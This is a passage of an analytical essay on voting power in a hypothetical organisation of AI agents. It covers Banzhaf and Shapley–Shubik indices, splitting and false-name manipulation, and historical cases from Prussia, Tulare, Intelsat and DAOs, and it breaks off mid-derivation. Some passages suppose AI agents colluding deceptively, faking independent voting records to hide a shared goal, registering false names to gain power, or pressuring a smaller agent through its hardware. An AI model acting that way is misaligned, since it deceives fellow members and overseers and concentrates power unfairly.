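At a quota of 67, the swings are 10, 6, 2, 2 and 0. A has a veto, because the other four have only 52 votes. E has 2% of the votes, but its vote never matters, since no coalition of the others is one or two votes short. At a quota of 100, everyone has a veto, so E is as powerful as A.

Small changes to the quota can also shift power substantially. If the organisation raises it from 51 to 53, B, C, D and E can no longer win without A. A's Banzhaf index rises from 57% to 70%, and E's falls to zero. Whoever sets the quota therefore influences how power is divided, even if nobody can dispute the formula for the weights.

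Raising the quota from 51 to 67 increases A's power by some indices and not by others, because a higher quota makes proposals easier to block and harder to pass. Das and Rezek describe two measures by Coleman that separate these effects. At a quota of 51, A could change its vote to make 13 of the 15 winning coalitions lose, or 13 of the 17 losing ones win. At 67, it could make all ten winning coalitions lose, but only ten of the 22 losing ones win. The Shapley–Shubik index rises because it gives a lot of weight to the case in which all the others are in favour and only A can stop them.

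A high quota also favours the existing rules. If each agent votes by tossing a coin, a proposal passes 47% of the time at a quota of 51 and 31% of the time at 67. Often neither side has enough votes to pass a proposal. At a quota of 67, for example, A and C can't pass anything with their 63 votes, even though only 37 votes oppose them. An agent that is content with the existing rules may gain more from a high quota than from extra votes. The American veto at the International Monetary Fund works the same way.

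The right quota can sometimes make power match weight. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, report earlier results showing that a quota of about half the votes very probably does this, under certain assumptions about how the weights arise. They also give examples where the quota is very close to half but power is far from proportional to weight. The same happens with the five agents, where a quota of 51 gives B less than half the power that its weight suggests.

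### When one member passes one half

Once one member has a simple majority of the votes, the others have no swings, and game theorists call them *dummies*. Power changes quickly just before that point. The next table shows what happens if A buys more computing power while the others' sizes and the simple-majority quota stay the same.

| A's votes | Total votes | Quota | A's swings | All swings | A's Banzhaf index |
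|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 100 | 51 | 13 | 23 | 57% |
| 49 | 101 | 51 | 14 | 22 | 64% |
| 52 | 104 | 53 | 15 | 19 | 79% |
| 53 | 105 | 53 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

Five extra units raise A's share of the power from 57% to 100%, although its share of the votes rises by less than three percentage points. The first of those units also raises E's power from 4% to 9%, because A and E can now win together. Once A has 53 units, E again has no power, and neither does B, despite its 30 votes.

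A two-thirds quota would delay this, because A would need 104 units to pass proposals alone, twice what the others hold together. But A would have a veto with more than a third of the votes, which it already holds. Raising the quota therefore can't by itself remove a very large member's dominance, because that member could still block proposals even when it couldn't pass them alone.

### Splitting one member into two

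Splitting gains no votes when votes are proportional to size, but it can still change a member's power. Suppose A becomes two agents, A1 and A2, that make up their own minds independently. At a quota of 51, the swings are now:

| Member | Votes | Swings | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 24 | 13 | 25.0% |
| A2 | 24 | 13 | 25.0% |
| B | 30 | 19 | 36.5% |
| C | 15 | 3 | 5.8% |
| D | 5 | 3 | 5.8% |
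| E | 2 | 1 | 1.9% |

The joint share of A's two halves falls from 13/23 (57%) to 26/52 (50%). B gains the most. When the two halves disagree, B decides the result however C, D and E vote, and this accounts for 16 of its 19 swings.

If A1 and A2 always vote together, they are still a single block of 48 votes, and the original calculation applies. The register lists six names either way, so the index can't be used to determine whether A1 and A2 really decide separately, and whoever calculates it has to know this from another source.

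Splitting A in half turned its 13 swings into exactly 26 because each old swing became two new ones. If a coalition that A could have completed is missing 24 votes or fewer, either half can complete it alone, so each has one swing. If it is missing more, both halves have to join, and each has a swing once the other is in. A's share fell because the others' swings rose faster, from 10 to 26.

### False names

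Computer scientists call registering under several names to gain power *false-name manipulation*. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, show that the effect of splitting depends heavily on the quota. Consider three members with 2 votes each, one of which splits into two members with 1 vote each. At a quota of 6, the two new members' combined share of the power is a half on both the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices, up from the original member's third. At a quota of 4, the share stays at a third. At a quota of 5, it falls to a quarter on the Banzhaf index and a sixth on the Shapley–Shubik index.

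The same split can raise a member's power on one index and lower it on the other. If one member has 2 votes, four others have 1 each and the quota is 5, splitting the larger member into two one-vote members lowers its combined Shapley–Shubik index from 40% to 33% but raises its combined Banzhaf index from 29% to 33%.

Aziz and colleagues prove limits on how much a member can gain or lose by splitting in two. With *n* members, its Shapley–Shubik index can rise by a factor of at most 2*n*/(*n* + 1), which is always less than 2, and fall by a factor of at most (*n* + 1)/2. Among the five agents, A would reach the upper limit at a quota of 100, where splitting would raise its share from a fifth to a third, a factor of 10/6. A member's Banzhaf index can at most double because, by the counting argument above, the splitter's swings exactly double and no other member's swings fall. Possible losses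 on the Banzhaf index also grow with the number of members.

Despite that last gain, A's two vetoes don't let it block anything it couldn't already block with one. Gafni and colleagues point out that splitting may leave a member's influence unchanged if its parts still vote as a bloc, but can increase the payments it is able to extract. The danger is greatest if an organisation divides its profits according to a power index, because registering a second name would then bring in money directly. It would be safer to divide profits by contribution and use the indices only to check how a voting rule works.

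### Whether members can find a profitable split

Aziz and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard on both indices. No known method therefore solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists. The indices also take a lot of work to calculate exactly, because each extra member doubles the number of coalitions.

In practice, this offers little protection. Aziz and colleagues generated random games with 5 to 24 members and had a computer try every way of dividing one member's votes into two whole numbers. At least one split increased the member's total power in more than 95.5% of the games on the Shapley–Shubik index and more than 92.5% on the Banzhaf index. Most splits reduced its power, so a member that split its votes at random would probably lose power.

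The computer estimated the indices from random samples. According to the formula that Aziz and colleagues give, about six million samples will almost certainly put an estimate within a tenth of a percentage point of the true value, regardless of the number of members. An AI agent could easily draw that many samples before each vote. However, the members in these games were fairly similar in size, averaging 200 votes with a standard deviation of at most 50. The success rates may be quite different where some members are thousands of times larger than others.

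A member that takes over another member's votes can lose power on the Banzhaf index, but never on the Shapley–Shubik index. In one example from Aziz and colleagues, members have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes and the quota is 11. When the largest member absorbs one of the smallest, its Banzhaf index falls from 47.8% to 47.2%. This drop probably reflects how the index measures power more than a real weakening of the member's position, since the member now has more votes and wins at least as often.

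### One large member among thousands of small ones

An organisation of AI agents might have a few very large members and a great many tiny ones. Gafni and colleagues study this case, calling a member small if it has one vote and big if it has more. They prove that the big members' joint power, measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, is never more than twice their share of the votes, however they split themselves. It can be much less, for example when a decision must be unanimous. They also conjecture that splitting never reduces the big members' joint power by more than half. An exhaustive search of small games supports this, but they have not proved it.

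The Banzhaf index has no such ceiling. In one of their examples, a member with 3,200 votes faces 64,000 members with one vote each, and the quota is half the total. The large member has 1/21 of the votes, less than 5%, and almost all the power. If the small members each vote by coin toss, the number voting yes is nearly always within a few hundred of 32,000. The large member decides the result whenever that number is within about 1,600 of 32,000, which is practically always.

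The Shapley–Shubik index gives the same member 5% of the power, so the two standard measures would lead an organisation to opposite conclusions about whether to worry about this member.

### What the indices assume about votes

The answers differ because each index makes a different assumption about voters, as Das and Rezek stress. The Banzhaf index assumes that each member votes by an independent coin toss. The Shapley–Shubik index in effect assumes that each proposal has a level of appeal, equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and that every member supports it with that probability. Because members share this probability, they tend to vote alike. The 64,000 small members split closely enough for the large one to decide only when the proposal's appeal is between about 47.5% and 52.5%, which happens one time in twenty.

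Neither assumption describes agents with fixed goals. Zwillinger (2013), in *Voting Power of Teams Working Together*, extends the Banzhaf index to members who favour one side. He counts only the part of a vote that is still "in play", so a member that is 99% certain to provide the deciding votes counts for 1%, and one that always votes the same way has no power. He reasons that nobody needs to bargain with a voter whose mind is made up. That makes sense as a measure of bargaining power, but it would be a mistake to use it to judge whether copied voters are a threat, because a thousand copies that always support one policy would have no power on this measure and could still decide the vote.

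Correlated votes also change which weights are best. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2012) models a council where each country's delegate votes with the majority at home. Lineages of agents could send delegates in the same way. Because a delegate represents only the margin between the two sides, the best weight for a group is its expected margin. In a group of 10,000 members who vote independently, that margin is about 80 votes. If a shared bias sways them, and every strength of bias is equally likely, it is about 5,000. The margin grows in proportion to the group's size when members share a bias, but only with the square root of its size when they vote independently, which is the basis of the Penrose square-root rule.

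Kirsch and Langner also find that when a bias affects every group at once and the groups are very large, any set of weights does about as well as any other, because nearly all the delegates vote the same way. If every agent in an organisation ran on one model and had no conflicting interests, the choice between head-counts and economic weighting would rarely affect a decision.

### How alike language models are

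Recent tests suggest that today's models are far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. For human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made no real difference.

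If members' errors are equally correlated, the formula used earlier to discount similar voters also gives the number of independent forecasters a group is equivalent to. A hundred models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, while a hundred people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to nearly five.

Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

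*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined larger collections, including one of 349 models and one of 71. Models agreed more in their mistakes when they had features in common and when they were more accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. If greater accuracy makes models' mistakes more alike, more accurate agents may vote less independently than those tested so far.

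All three tests compared models with a reference answer, but in many votes, agents running on the same model may serve principals with opposite interests. It is still unknown how similarly such agents vote in real organisations, and this probably depends on how closely they follow their principals. The correlations are most relevant to questions of judgement, such as whether an investment is sound or a new member is trustworthy.

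### Recalculating with correlated votes

Suppose that A and B run on similar models and their votes have a correlation of 0.77, while C, D and E vote independently. Each agent is still equally likely to vote for or against. At a quota of 51, C, D and E can be decisive only when A and B disagree. A and B disagree half the time if their votes are independent, and (1 − *r*)/2 of the time if their votes have a correlation of *r*, which is about 11.5% here. The chance of being decisive therefore falls from 19% to 4% for C and D, and from 6% to about 1% for E, even though the agents' weights and the standard forms of both indices stay the same.

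Correlation also removes most of the power B seemed to gain when A split in two. B is decisive 59% of the time if A1 and A2 vote independently, 28% if their votes have a correlation of 0.77, and 19% if they always agree, the same as before the split. If A1 and A2 are copies of one model, the figure is likely to be close to 19%. An organisation that treated them as independent would conclude that A had given up much of its power by splitting, when it had given up very little.

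An organisation could use its own voting records instead of assuming that members vote by coin toss. Das and Rezek define a member's influence as the probability that a proposal passes if the member does all it can to pass it, minus the probability that it passes if the member does all it can to block it. This definition works with any pattern of votes, but records alone can mislead. If B always votes as A does and their side always wins, B looks all-powerful, even if it would lose most votes in which it opposed A. To distinguish B's influence from A's, the organisation would need cases in which they disagreed, and agents built on the same model may rarely disagree. Agents that share a hidden goal could also disagree on purpose in minor votes to make their records look independent before an important one.

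## What happened where votes followed money

Power indices can't show whether a large member will use its power to enrich itself or just to keep the organisation running. The evidence comes from human institutions that have tied votes to money, including Prussian towns, a Californian water district, the satellite organisation Intelsat, ordinary companies and blockchain organisations. These cases aren't a fair sample, because people tend to write about such institutions after a lawsuit, a revolution or a theft.

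### Prussia's three classes

From 1849 to 1918, Prussia elected the lower house of its parliament under the three-class franchise. Towns in most Prussian provinces elected their councils in a similar way. Officials listed a district's voters, all of them men, from the highest payer of direct taxes to the lowest. The men at the top of the list who together paid a third of the tax formed the first class, the next men who together paid another third formed the second, and everyone else formed the third. In a town, each class elected a third of the council. In parliamentary elections, each class chose the same number of electors, who then chose the members of parliament.

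In parliamentary elections, a first-class voter had on average about 17.5 times as many votes as a third-class voter, according to Becker and Hornung (2020), in *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-class Franchise*. The gap could be far wider in a rich city. These were the voters for Berlin's council in 1912:

| Class | Voters | Share of voters | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 936 | 0.2% | one third |
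| Second | 32,096 | 8.3% | one third |
| Third | 353,704 | 91.5% | one third |

One first-class vote in Berlin therefore counted for as much as 378 third-class votes.

In some places, one or two taxpayers filled a whole class. Essen's first class had four members while the last male heir of the Krupp steelmaking family was alive, and grew to 600 when he died. In Horst-Emscher, now part of Gelsenkirchen, the Nordstern colliery was the only first-class voter and dominated the local council, according to *„Für die Geschichte Gelsenkirchens ist ein neues Blatt aufgeschlagen“. Frauenwahlrecht in Gelsenkirchen*. In another industrial commune, in 1913, a factory was the only first-class voter, and its director cast its vote to elect one councillor. He then voted alone in the second class, as a private taxpayer, and elected himself.

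Mining companies used this kind of influence to control local taxes. Cutting every tax rate by the same proportion would not have lost them any votes, because a voter's class depended on his share of the total tax, not on the amount he paid.

Voting power also jumped abruptly between classes. Becker and Hornung give the example of a ward in 1861 where the three largest taxpayers paid 270 thalers each. Two of them were put in the first class, while the third shared the second class with ten men who paid 260 thalers in total. In 1903, even the German chancellor voted in the third class, because he lived in a very rich district.

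AI agents could exploit such jumps easily. Suppose the five agents elect a council of three by the Prussian method. A holds more than a third of the units, so it fills the first class alone. The other 52 units divide into halves of 26. B, with 30, fills the second class, and C, D and E share the third. A chooses only one councillor, although it holds 48 units. But A could register as four members, one with 34 units and three that share the other 14. The largest would still fill the first class. B and C would now be in the second, and A's three small members would outvote D and E in the third, so A would choose two of the three councillors.

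In national politics, the system helped conservatives and hurt the Social Democrats, the workers' party. In 1913 the German Conservative Party won 149 of 443 seats with about 15% of the first-stage votes, while the Social Democrats won ten with about 28%. Outdated constituency boundaries and low turnout in conservative areas explain part of this gap. Voting was also public. The third class voted first and the first class could watch, so a worker might have to name his candidate in front of his employer.

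Becker and Hornung used 329 recorded votes in parliament between 1867 and 1903 to test the conclusion of many historians that the franchise let large landowners run Prussia in their own interest. Members did vote more conservatively where landownership was concentrated, but where votes were more unequal, they tended to support more liberal economic policies, especially in regions with large-scale industry. Becker and Hornung's explanation is that factory owners had become rich enough to push landowners out of the top class. They also looked closely at five important debates, on subjects such as school fees and the nationalisation of railways, and estimated that a typical increase in vote inequality would have reversed two of the results in the liberals' favour.

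This is good evidence that votes tied to money don't always entrench an old elite, but weaker evidence that they serve the public. Liberals at the time mostly wanted low taxes and free markets, which suited factory owners, so the system may simply have served whoever was getting rich. Becker and Hornung also compare only constituencies that used the three-class system, so their results don't show what parliament would have done if all votes had been equal.

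The people who gained from the rule could also block its repeal. A reform bill failed in 1910, partly because the left would accept nothing less than equal votes. Becker and Hornung summarise Ziblatt's finding that when the lower house voted on abolition in 1912, members from areas of concentrated landownership were more likely to defend the system. Equal votes came only in November 1918, when a revolutionary government imposed them.

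### A water district run by its largest landowner

The case for economic weighting was much stronger in California's Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District than in Prussia, whose parliament made laws for millions of people. The district had 77 residents and existed to store and distribute water for farming, according to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973).

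Only landowners, including companies and people who lived elsewhere, could elect the district's directors. Tenants and other residents without land couldn't vote. Each landowner had one vote for every $100, or fraction of $100, of their land's assessed value. Four corporations farmed about 85% of the district's 193,000 acres. The largest, the J. G. Boswell Company, had 37,825 votes, while several small owners had one each.

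A group of landowners, tenants and residents sued, and lost by six votes to three. The majority gave these reasons:

- The district had a narrow purpose. It had no schools, roads or police, so the constitutional rule of one person, one vote did not apply to it.
- Landowners bore all the costs, in proportion to the benefits. For one project, the district charged $13.26 an acre. Boswell owed $817,685, and three small owners with one vote each owed $46 between them.
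- California's legislature could reasonably have thought that landowners wouldn't accept such charges on their land without a "dominant voice" in the district.
- If short-term tenants could vote, large landowners might create leases for loyal employees.

The worry about loyal tenants resembles the problem of copied agents. A landowner could write a hundred short leases in an afternoon, each creating a real tenant. California avoided the problem by attaching votes to the land rather than to the people on it. A tenant who wanted to vote could try to negotiate for the landlord's vote as part of the lease.

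Small owners had one protection. A new project needed a majority of the voters as well as a majority of the votes. According to the Court, 189 landowners made up a majority, and the smallest 189 owned only 2.34% of the land. Together they could block a project that Boswell wanted.

That protection didn't extend to ordinary board decisions, and Justice William Douglas described the result in his dissent. In 1952, the Kern River's water had gone south into Buena Vista Lake, and this had protected Tulare Lake from flooding. When a great flood threatened the basin in 1969, the board voted six to four to shelve a motion to divert the water into Buena Vista Lake. Douglas wrote that it did so because Boswell had a long-term lease on farmland in the Buena Vista basin, where a flood would have disrupted the next season's crops. Water then covered 88,000 of the district's 193,000 acres. Ellison, a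 resident who had no vote and was one of the people who sued, lived 15½ feet below the level the water reached.

Douglas also wrote that Boswell's votes were enough to give it a majority of the board, and that the district had held no election since 1947, although the law provided for one every two years. Thomas Greer, the lawyer for those suing, told the US Supreme Court of one exception, a special election that his client had helped to call.

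The dissent's account of the board's motive deserves some caution, because the lower court decided the case on written statements and nobody had questioned the directors under oath. The majority did not discuss the vote on the flood. They treated flood control as incidental to storing water, and argued that being affected by the district can't be enough to entitle someone to a vote, since the district's charges also affect people who buy the food grown there.

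Even if Douglas was only partly right about the motive, the case illustrates how outside interests make a member's exposure hard to measure. Boswell's votes matched its land in the district almost perfectly, but Douglas blamed the decision on a lease Boswell held elsewhere.

Boswell also owned only about 32% of the land. Directors represented separate divisions of the district, which may be how the company could control the board without owning a majority. An organisation that divides its members into constituencies could therefore give one member control well before that member holds half of the total weight.

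### Intelsat and a majority that shrank

The largest member of Intelsat, an international organisation that built and ran a global network of communications satellites, gave up its majority. This account follows *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought.

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Members put in capital, paid for the service they used, and received a return on their investment. Votes depended on use, which the founders at first estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of its calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes.

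The other members had some power because fourteen kinds of important decision needed American votes plus another 12.5%, rather than just a simple majority. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. On budgets, contracts, launches and a few other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed within 60 days. So if the other three allies supported one of these decisions, the Europeans could delay it but not block it.

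The founders' shares shrank as new countries joined, but new members could never have more than 17% in total, and the agreement guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. The American majority ended only with the permanent agreements of 1973, which capped the US share at 40% regardless of use. Over the next few years, Intelsat took over management of the network from the American company COMSAT.

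The United States lost its majority through renegotiation, not in a vote. In 1964 it wanted an agreement quickly, while the terms suited it, and to get one, it promised to renegotiate later. American officials expected the later terms to be worse for them, but they accepted this because a system that other countries had joined willingly was more useful in the Cold War than one the United States had imposed, and because the network needed ground stations abroad.

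Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. But few large members have political reasons to share power as strong as those of the United States. The most useful lesson for an organisation of agents is probably that smaller members have more leverage before the system exists. The other countries secured the promise to renegotiate while the United States still needed their signatures. Once A runs everything, B, C, D and E will have much less to offer in return for a cap.

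### Shareholders and the managers who vote for them

Most companies have allocated votes by money invested for so long that people rarely question it. Many early companies gave each investor one vote, however much they invested, but this became less common in the late nineteenth century.

But the person whose money is at stake often doesn't cast the vote. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that this gives a few large asset managers a lot of voting power, although these managers know little about what individual investors want.

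Some of these firms, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have begun to let investors choose how the fund votes on their behalf. Investors pick from a short list of policies, such as one focused on environmental and social issues or one based on religious guidelines, instead of voting on each proposal. In Vanguard's pilot programme, only 2% of eligible investors took part. A small investor has little to gain from studying hundreds of proposals a year, because one small holding almost never changes a result.

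Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative. The design works as follows:

1. Each investor answers multiple-choice and open-ended questions about their background and views, and can update the answers later.
2. A language model uses the answers to estimate the probability *p*(*i*) that investor *i* would support a particular proposal. The fund can either put the answers in the model's prompt or train the model further on that investor's preferences.
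3. The fund weights each estimate by the investor's share of the fund, *v*(*i*), which is the amount the investor put in divided by the total.
4. It adds up *v*(*i*) × *p*(*i*) for all investors to get the fund's overall level of support.
5. It then votes its shares for and against in that proportion, or casts them all for the side with more support.

The proposal leaves open some details that could change the result. Suppose three investors own 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and the model estimates that they would support a measure with probabilities of 40%, 80% and 90%. The weighted total is 24 + 24 + 9, or 57%, so the fund supports the measure. If the fund first rounds each estimate to a yes or a no, which the proposal also allows, the largest investor counts as a no and the other two as yes, so support falls to 40% and the fund opposes the measure.

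How the fund casts its votes also matters. If it owns 10% of a company and supports a proposal by 57% to 43%, voting in proportion adds 5.7 percentage points in favor and 4.3 against, a difference of 1.4. Voting as a block adds all 10 points in favor. This gives the fund much more power, but it also counts the 43% minority's votes toward a proposal they oppose.

The design is still a proposal. Fulay and colleagues suggest testing it by comparing the model's predictions with investors' real votes. They warn that the predictions may be less accurate for some groups than for others, and that investors could lose interest altogether once a machine votes for them. They also hope that a representative could eventually vote as its investor would if they had more time and knowledge, but this would be hard to check because the investor never cast that vote.

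AI representatives would take power from fund managers without making investors more equal, since someone with a thousand times as much money would still have a thousand times the voting weight. They could also give some of that power to whoever supplies the model. If one model represented ten million investors and had a slight bias towards company management, that bias would apply to all of their votes.

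### Buying and borrowing votes in token organisations

In DAOs, votes usually come with tradable tokens. AI agents such as Jmai have begun to take part, but two earlier votes by human token holders show how quickly money can buy control.

In April 2022 an attacker took over Beanstalk, a project that ran a digital currency on Ethereum. The attacker borrowed about a billion dollars' worth of cryptocurrency through a flash loan, which has to be repaid within the same blockchain transaction. That bought more than two thirds of the votes for a few seconds. The attacker passed a proposal that emptied the project's reserves, then repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. Every vote was valid under the rules, which counted tokens at the moment of voting and let a large enough majority act immediately. A requirement to hold tokens for even a day before voting would have stopped this attack.

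A slower and more ambiguous case occurred at Compound, a lending service, in July 2024. A group of large holders proposed moving 499,000 of Compound's own COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product that the group controlled. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Holders voted only about 13% of Compound's ten million tokens, so less than 7% of the total was enough to pass it. The group dropped the plan within days, after negotiating over a new scheme to pay token holders part of Compound's reserves.

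The low turnout makes the Compound vote especially worrying, although a single vote can't show how typical it was. Someone who buys tokens to control an organisation may need far fewer than 51% of them, because they only have to outvote the other members who turn up.

The proposal would also have used votes to obtain more votes. The 499,000 tokens were 5% of the total supply, and each could give whoever controlled it a vote.

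### When votes turn into resources and back into votes

If an organisation weights votes by wealth and also decides by vote how to distribute new wealth, a small advantage can grow without anybody cheating. A simple model of the five agents shows how. It makes these assumptions:

- Votes are always proportional to wealth, and a proposal needs more than half of them.
- In each round, the organisation produces new wealth equal to 5% of the existing total.
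- Each agent gets a share of the new wealth equal to its Banzhaf index. This is a rough stand-in for bargaining, in which agents that can change more decisions demand more.
- Nobody joins, leaves, splits, merges, spends anything or has any other income.

At the start, A has 48 of 100 units and 13/23 of the power. In the first round it therefore gets 13/23 of 5 units, or 2.83, which brings it to 50.83 units out of 105. Its share of the total rises from 48% to 48.4%. In general, a member with share *s* and power *β* ends the round with a share of

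(*s* + 0.05*β*) / 1.05.

A member's share of the wealth therefore grows whenever its power is greater than that share. The table shows A's power during each round and every agent's percentage of total wealth at the end of the round.

| Round | A's power | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 48.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 56.5% | 48.4 | 29.2 | 14.9 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 63.6% | 49.1 | 28.2 | 14.6 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
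| 3 | 63.6% | 49.8 | 27.3 | 14.4 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 63.6% | 50.5 | 26.5 | 14.1 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 100.0% | 52.8 | 25.2 | 13.4 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

A's power jumps after the first round because A and E can now win together. In the fourth round A's share of the wealth passes one half. From then on A has all the power and gets all the new wealth, and by the twentieth round its share is 77%.

The smallest agents do well at first. E's share grows by half in four rounds, because its vote is worth more to A than its size suggests. A's and E's gains both come at the expense of B and C. If the members reviewed the results after the third round, D and E might well vote to continue, although their shares begin a lasting decline two rounds later.

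The timing depends on the assumptions. If the organisation shares out 1% each round, A passes one half in the fifteenth round. If the Shapley–Shubik index replaces Banzhaf's, A passes it in the fifth. If the 5% comes from a levy on all members in proportion to their wealth instead of from new production, A still passes it in the fourth, but the others also get poorer in absolute terms.

The largest member does not always gain. If three agents have 40, 35 and 25 units, any two can outvote the third, so each has a third of the voting power. The largest agent's share falls from 40% to 39.7% in the first round, and the three gradually move towards equality. The danger arises when one member has a larger share of the power than of the weight, as A does.

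Sharing the new wealth in proportion to weight removes the drift. A would get 48% of the 5 units, or 2.4, and have 50.4 units out of 105, which is still 48%. Every other member's share would also stay the same, since (*s* + 0.05*s*)/1.05 = *s*. Voting would leave the organisation as unequal as it was at the start.

The members would have to ensure that an ordinary majority vote could not change that sharing rule. Otherwise A and any partner whose votes gave it a majority could replace the rule with one that favoured them both, just as A and D could divide a surplus between themselves.

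Some organisations have weakened the link between votes and wealth. At Intelsat, votes depended on how much a country used the satellites, so the United States couldn't increase its share of the vote by awarding itself money. In the Tulare district, Boswell would have had to turn its gains into more land or more valuable land to get votes from them. In a token organisation, the treasury often holds the same tokens that members vote with, so members who award themselves tokens from it also gain votes. The same would happen in an organisation of agents that weighted votes by computing power and also distributed computing power.

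### What large voters contribute

Concentrated votes can also benefit everyone, including the small members.

A large owner has a good reason to pay attention. If better management would raise an organisation's value by 1%, an owner with half of it can justify spending far more on finding out how than an owner with a thousandth. The 2% participation in Vanguard's pilot fits this argument. Prussia also seems to fit at first sight, since 51% of first-class voters took part in the 1913 election but only 30% of third-class voters did.

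Many of the poorer Prussians who stayed at home probably did so because their votes hardly counted, or because their employers could watch them, rather than out of indifference. A year earlier, turnout in Prussia was 84.5% in the election for Germany's national parliament, where men had equal votes and a secret ballot. Those elections were also easier to attend, but Prussia's poorer voters were clearly not indifferent to politics. When people use voters' apathy to justify unequal votes, they can be pointing to an effect of the unequal votes themselves.

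The monitoring argument is also weaker for AI agents than for people. Reading a long proposal takes an investor an evening, but it may cost an agent only a fraction of a cent. Few small agents will lack the time to read a complicated plan, though some will still be unable to judge it.

The argument from funding has better support. Between its founding in 1926 and 1973, the Tulare district completed four multi-million-dollar projects, and landowners paid for them. Intelsat built a global network in five years with money from members who voted according to their use of it. In both cases, large contributors got control and small ones got a service they could not have built alone. But neither case proves that the control was necessary. The US Supreme Court relied on what California's legislature could reasonably have believed about landowners, not on evidence that they would have refused to pay,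 and it did not compare the district with a similar one that gave its members equal votes.

Concentrated votes may also keep an organisation together, since a member that usually gets its way has little reason to leave. Forethought reports that Intelsat made most of its early decisions unanimously. The members may have agreed, or the others may have seen no point in opposing the United States, which had 60% of the votes. But the United States stayed after its share was capped at 40%, and Intelsat lasted almost three more decades before its members privatised it in 2001. A large member may therefore need a substantial share of the votes to stay, but not a majority.

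### What changes when the voters are software

In these cases, control usually changed slowly. Boswell couldn't copy its fields, and Prussian factory owners took decades to displace landowners from the top class. Agents could go through the feedback model's rounds much faster. If an organisation recalculated votes and distributed resources every week, A's share would pass one half within a month.

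People's fortunes also break up in ways that an agent's might not. Krupp's death moved hundreds of Essen's taxpayers into the first class. People divide estates between heirs, retire, and lose interest in the family business. An agent with backups can keep its holdings indefinitely and keep using them for the same goals.

An agent's vote may be easier to watch than a Prussian worker's. If every vote leaves a permanent record, and A rents E the hardware it runs on, A can check how E voted and raise the rent if it dislikes the vote. A would then effectively control E's 2 votes. A secret ballot would protect E, but secrecy makes it harder to verify that each vote came from a member entitled to cast it. Cryptography can provide both secrecy and verification to some extent, but hiding the ballot achieves very little if E's host can read E's memory.

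All of these human bodies also answered to an outside authority. A new government abolished Prussia's three voting classes, though only after a lost war and a revolution. State officials had to approve the Tulare district's projects, and residents could take the district to court, although they lost. Treaties bound Intelsat's largest member, and company law limits what majority shareholders can do to the rest. Outside authorities were often slow, but they could correct a voting rule that its beneficiaries would never have given up. An organisation that AI agents set up on a blockchain, with members in many countries and no recognised legal form, may answer to no such authority. Its founders would have to settle in advance how the members could change the voting rule once one of them had most of the votes.

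## Rules between equal votes and proportional votes

Founders who settle a voting rule in advance can also choose one that gives larger members more votes, but less than proportionally to their size. Under most such rules, members can gain votes by splitting, as the proof about proportional votes implies, but A gains far more from splitting under some of these rules than under others.

### Square-root votes

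The simplest compromise gives each member votes equal to the square root of its size, so A has 24 times as much computing power as E but only about five times as many votes.

| Agent | Units | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Banzhaf index under proportional votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 6.9 | 34.8% | 38.5% | 56.5% |
| B | 30 | 5.5 | 27.5% | 23.1% | 13.0% |
| C | 15 | 3.9 | 19.4% | 23.1% | 13.0% |
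| D | 5 | 2.2 | 11.2% | 7.7% | 13.0% |
| E | 2 | 1.4 | 7.1% | 7.7% | 4.3% |

Both indices use a simple-majority quota. D loses power even though its share of the votes more than doubles, from 5% to 11.2%, because its votes are no longer enough to get A past the quota.

Agents can undo all of this by splitting. A member that divides into *n* equal parts multiplies its votes by √*n*, so A needs only four parts to get a majority, with 13.9 votes against the other four agents' combined 13.0. If A split into 48 members with one unit each, its votes would rise from 6.9 to 48, which is 79% of the total. If every agent split into one-unit members, there would be 100 votes and the result would be the same as under proportional voting.

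### Where the square root comes from

Lionel Penrose proposed square-root weights in 1946 for the United Nations General Assembly. His law is about groups of people who each send one delegate to a council. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, derive it roughly as follows:

1. A group of *N* people decides by majority how its delegate will vote. One person's vote matters only if the others split evenly.
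2. Let there be 2*j* others, each voting by an independent coin toss. The chance of an even split is (2*j*)!/(*j*!)² divided by 2^(2*j*), which for large groups is close to √(2/(π*N*)).
3. A person's influence on the council is this chance multiplied by the chance that the delegate's vote decides the council's vote.
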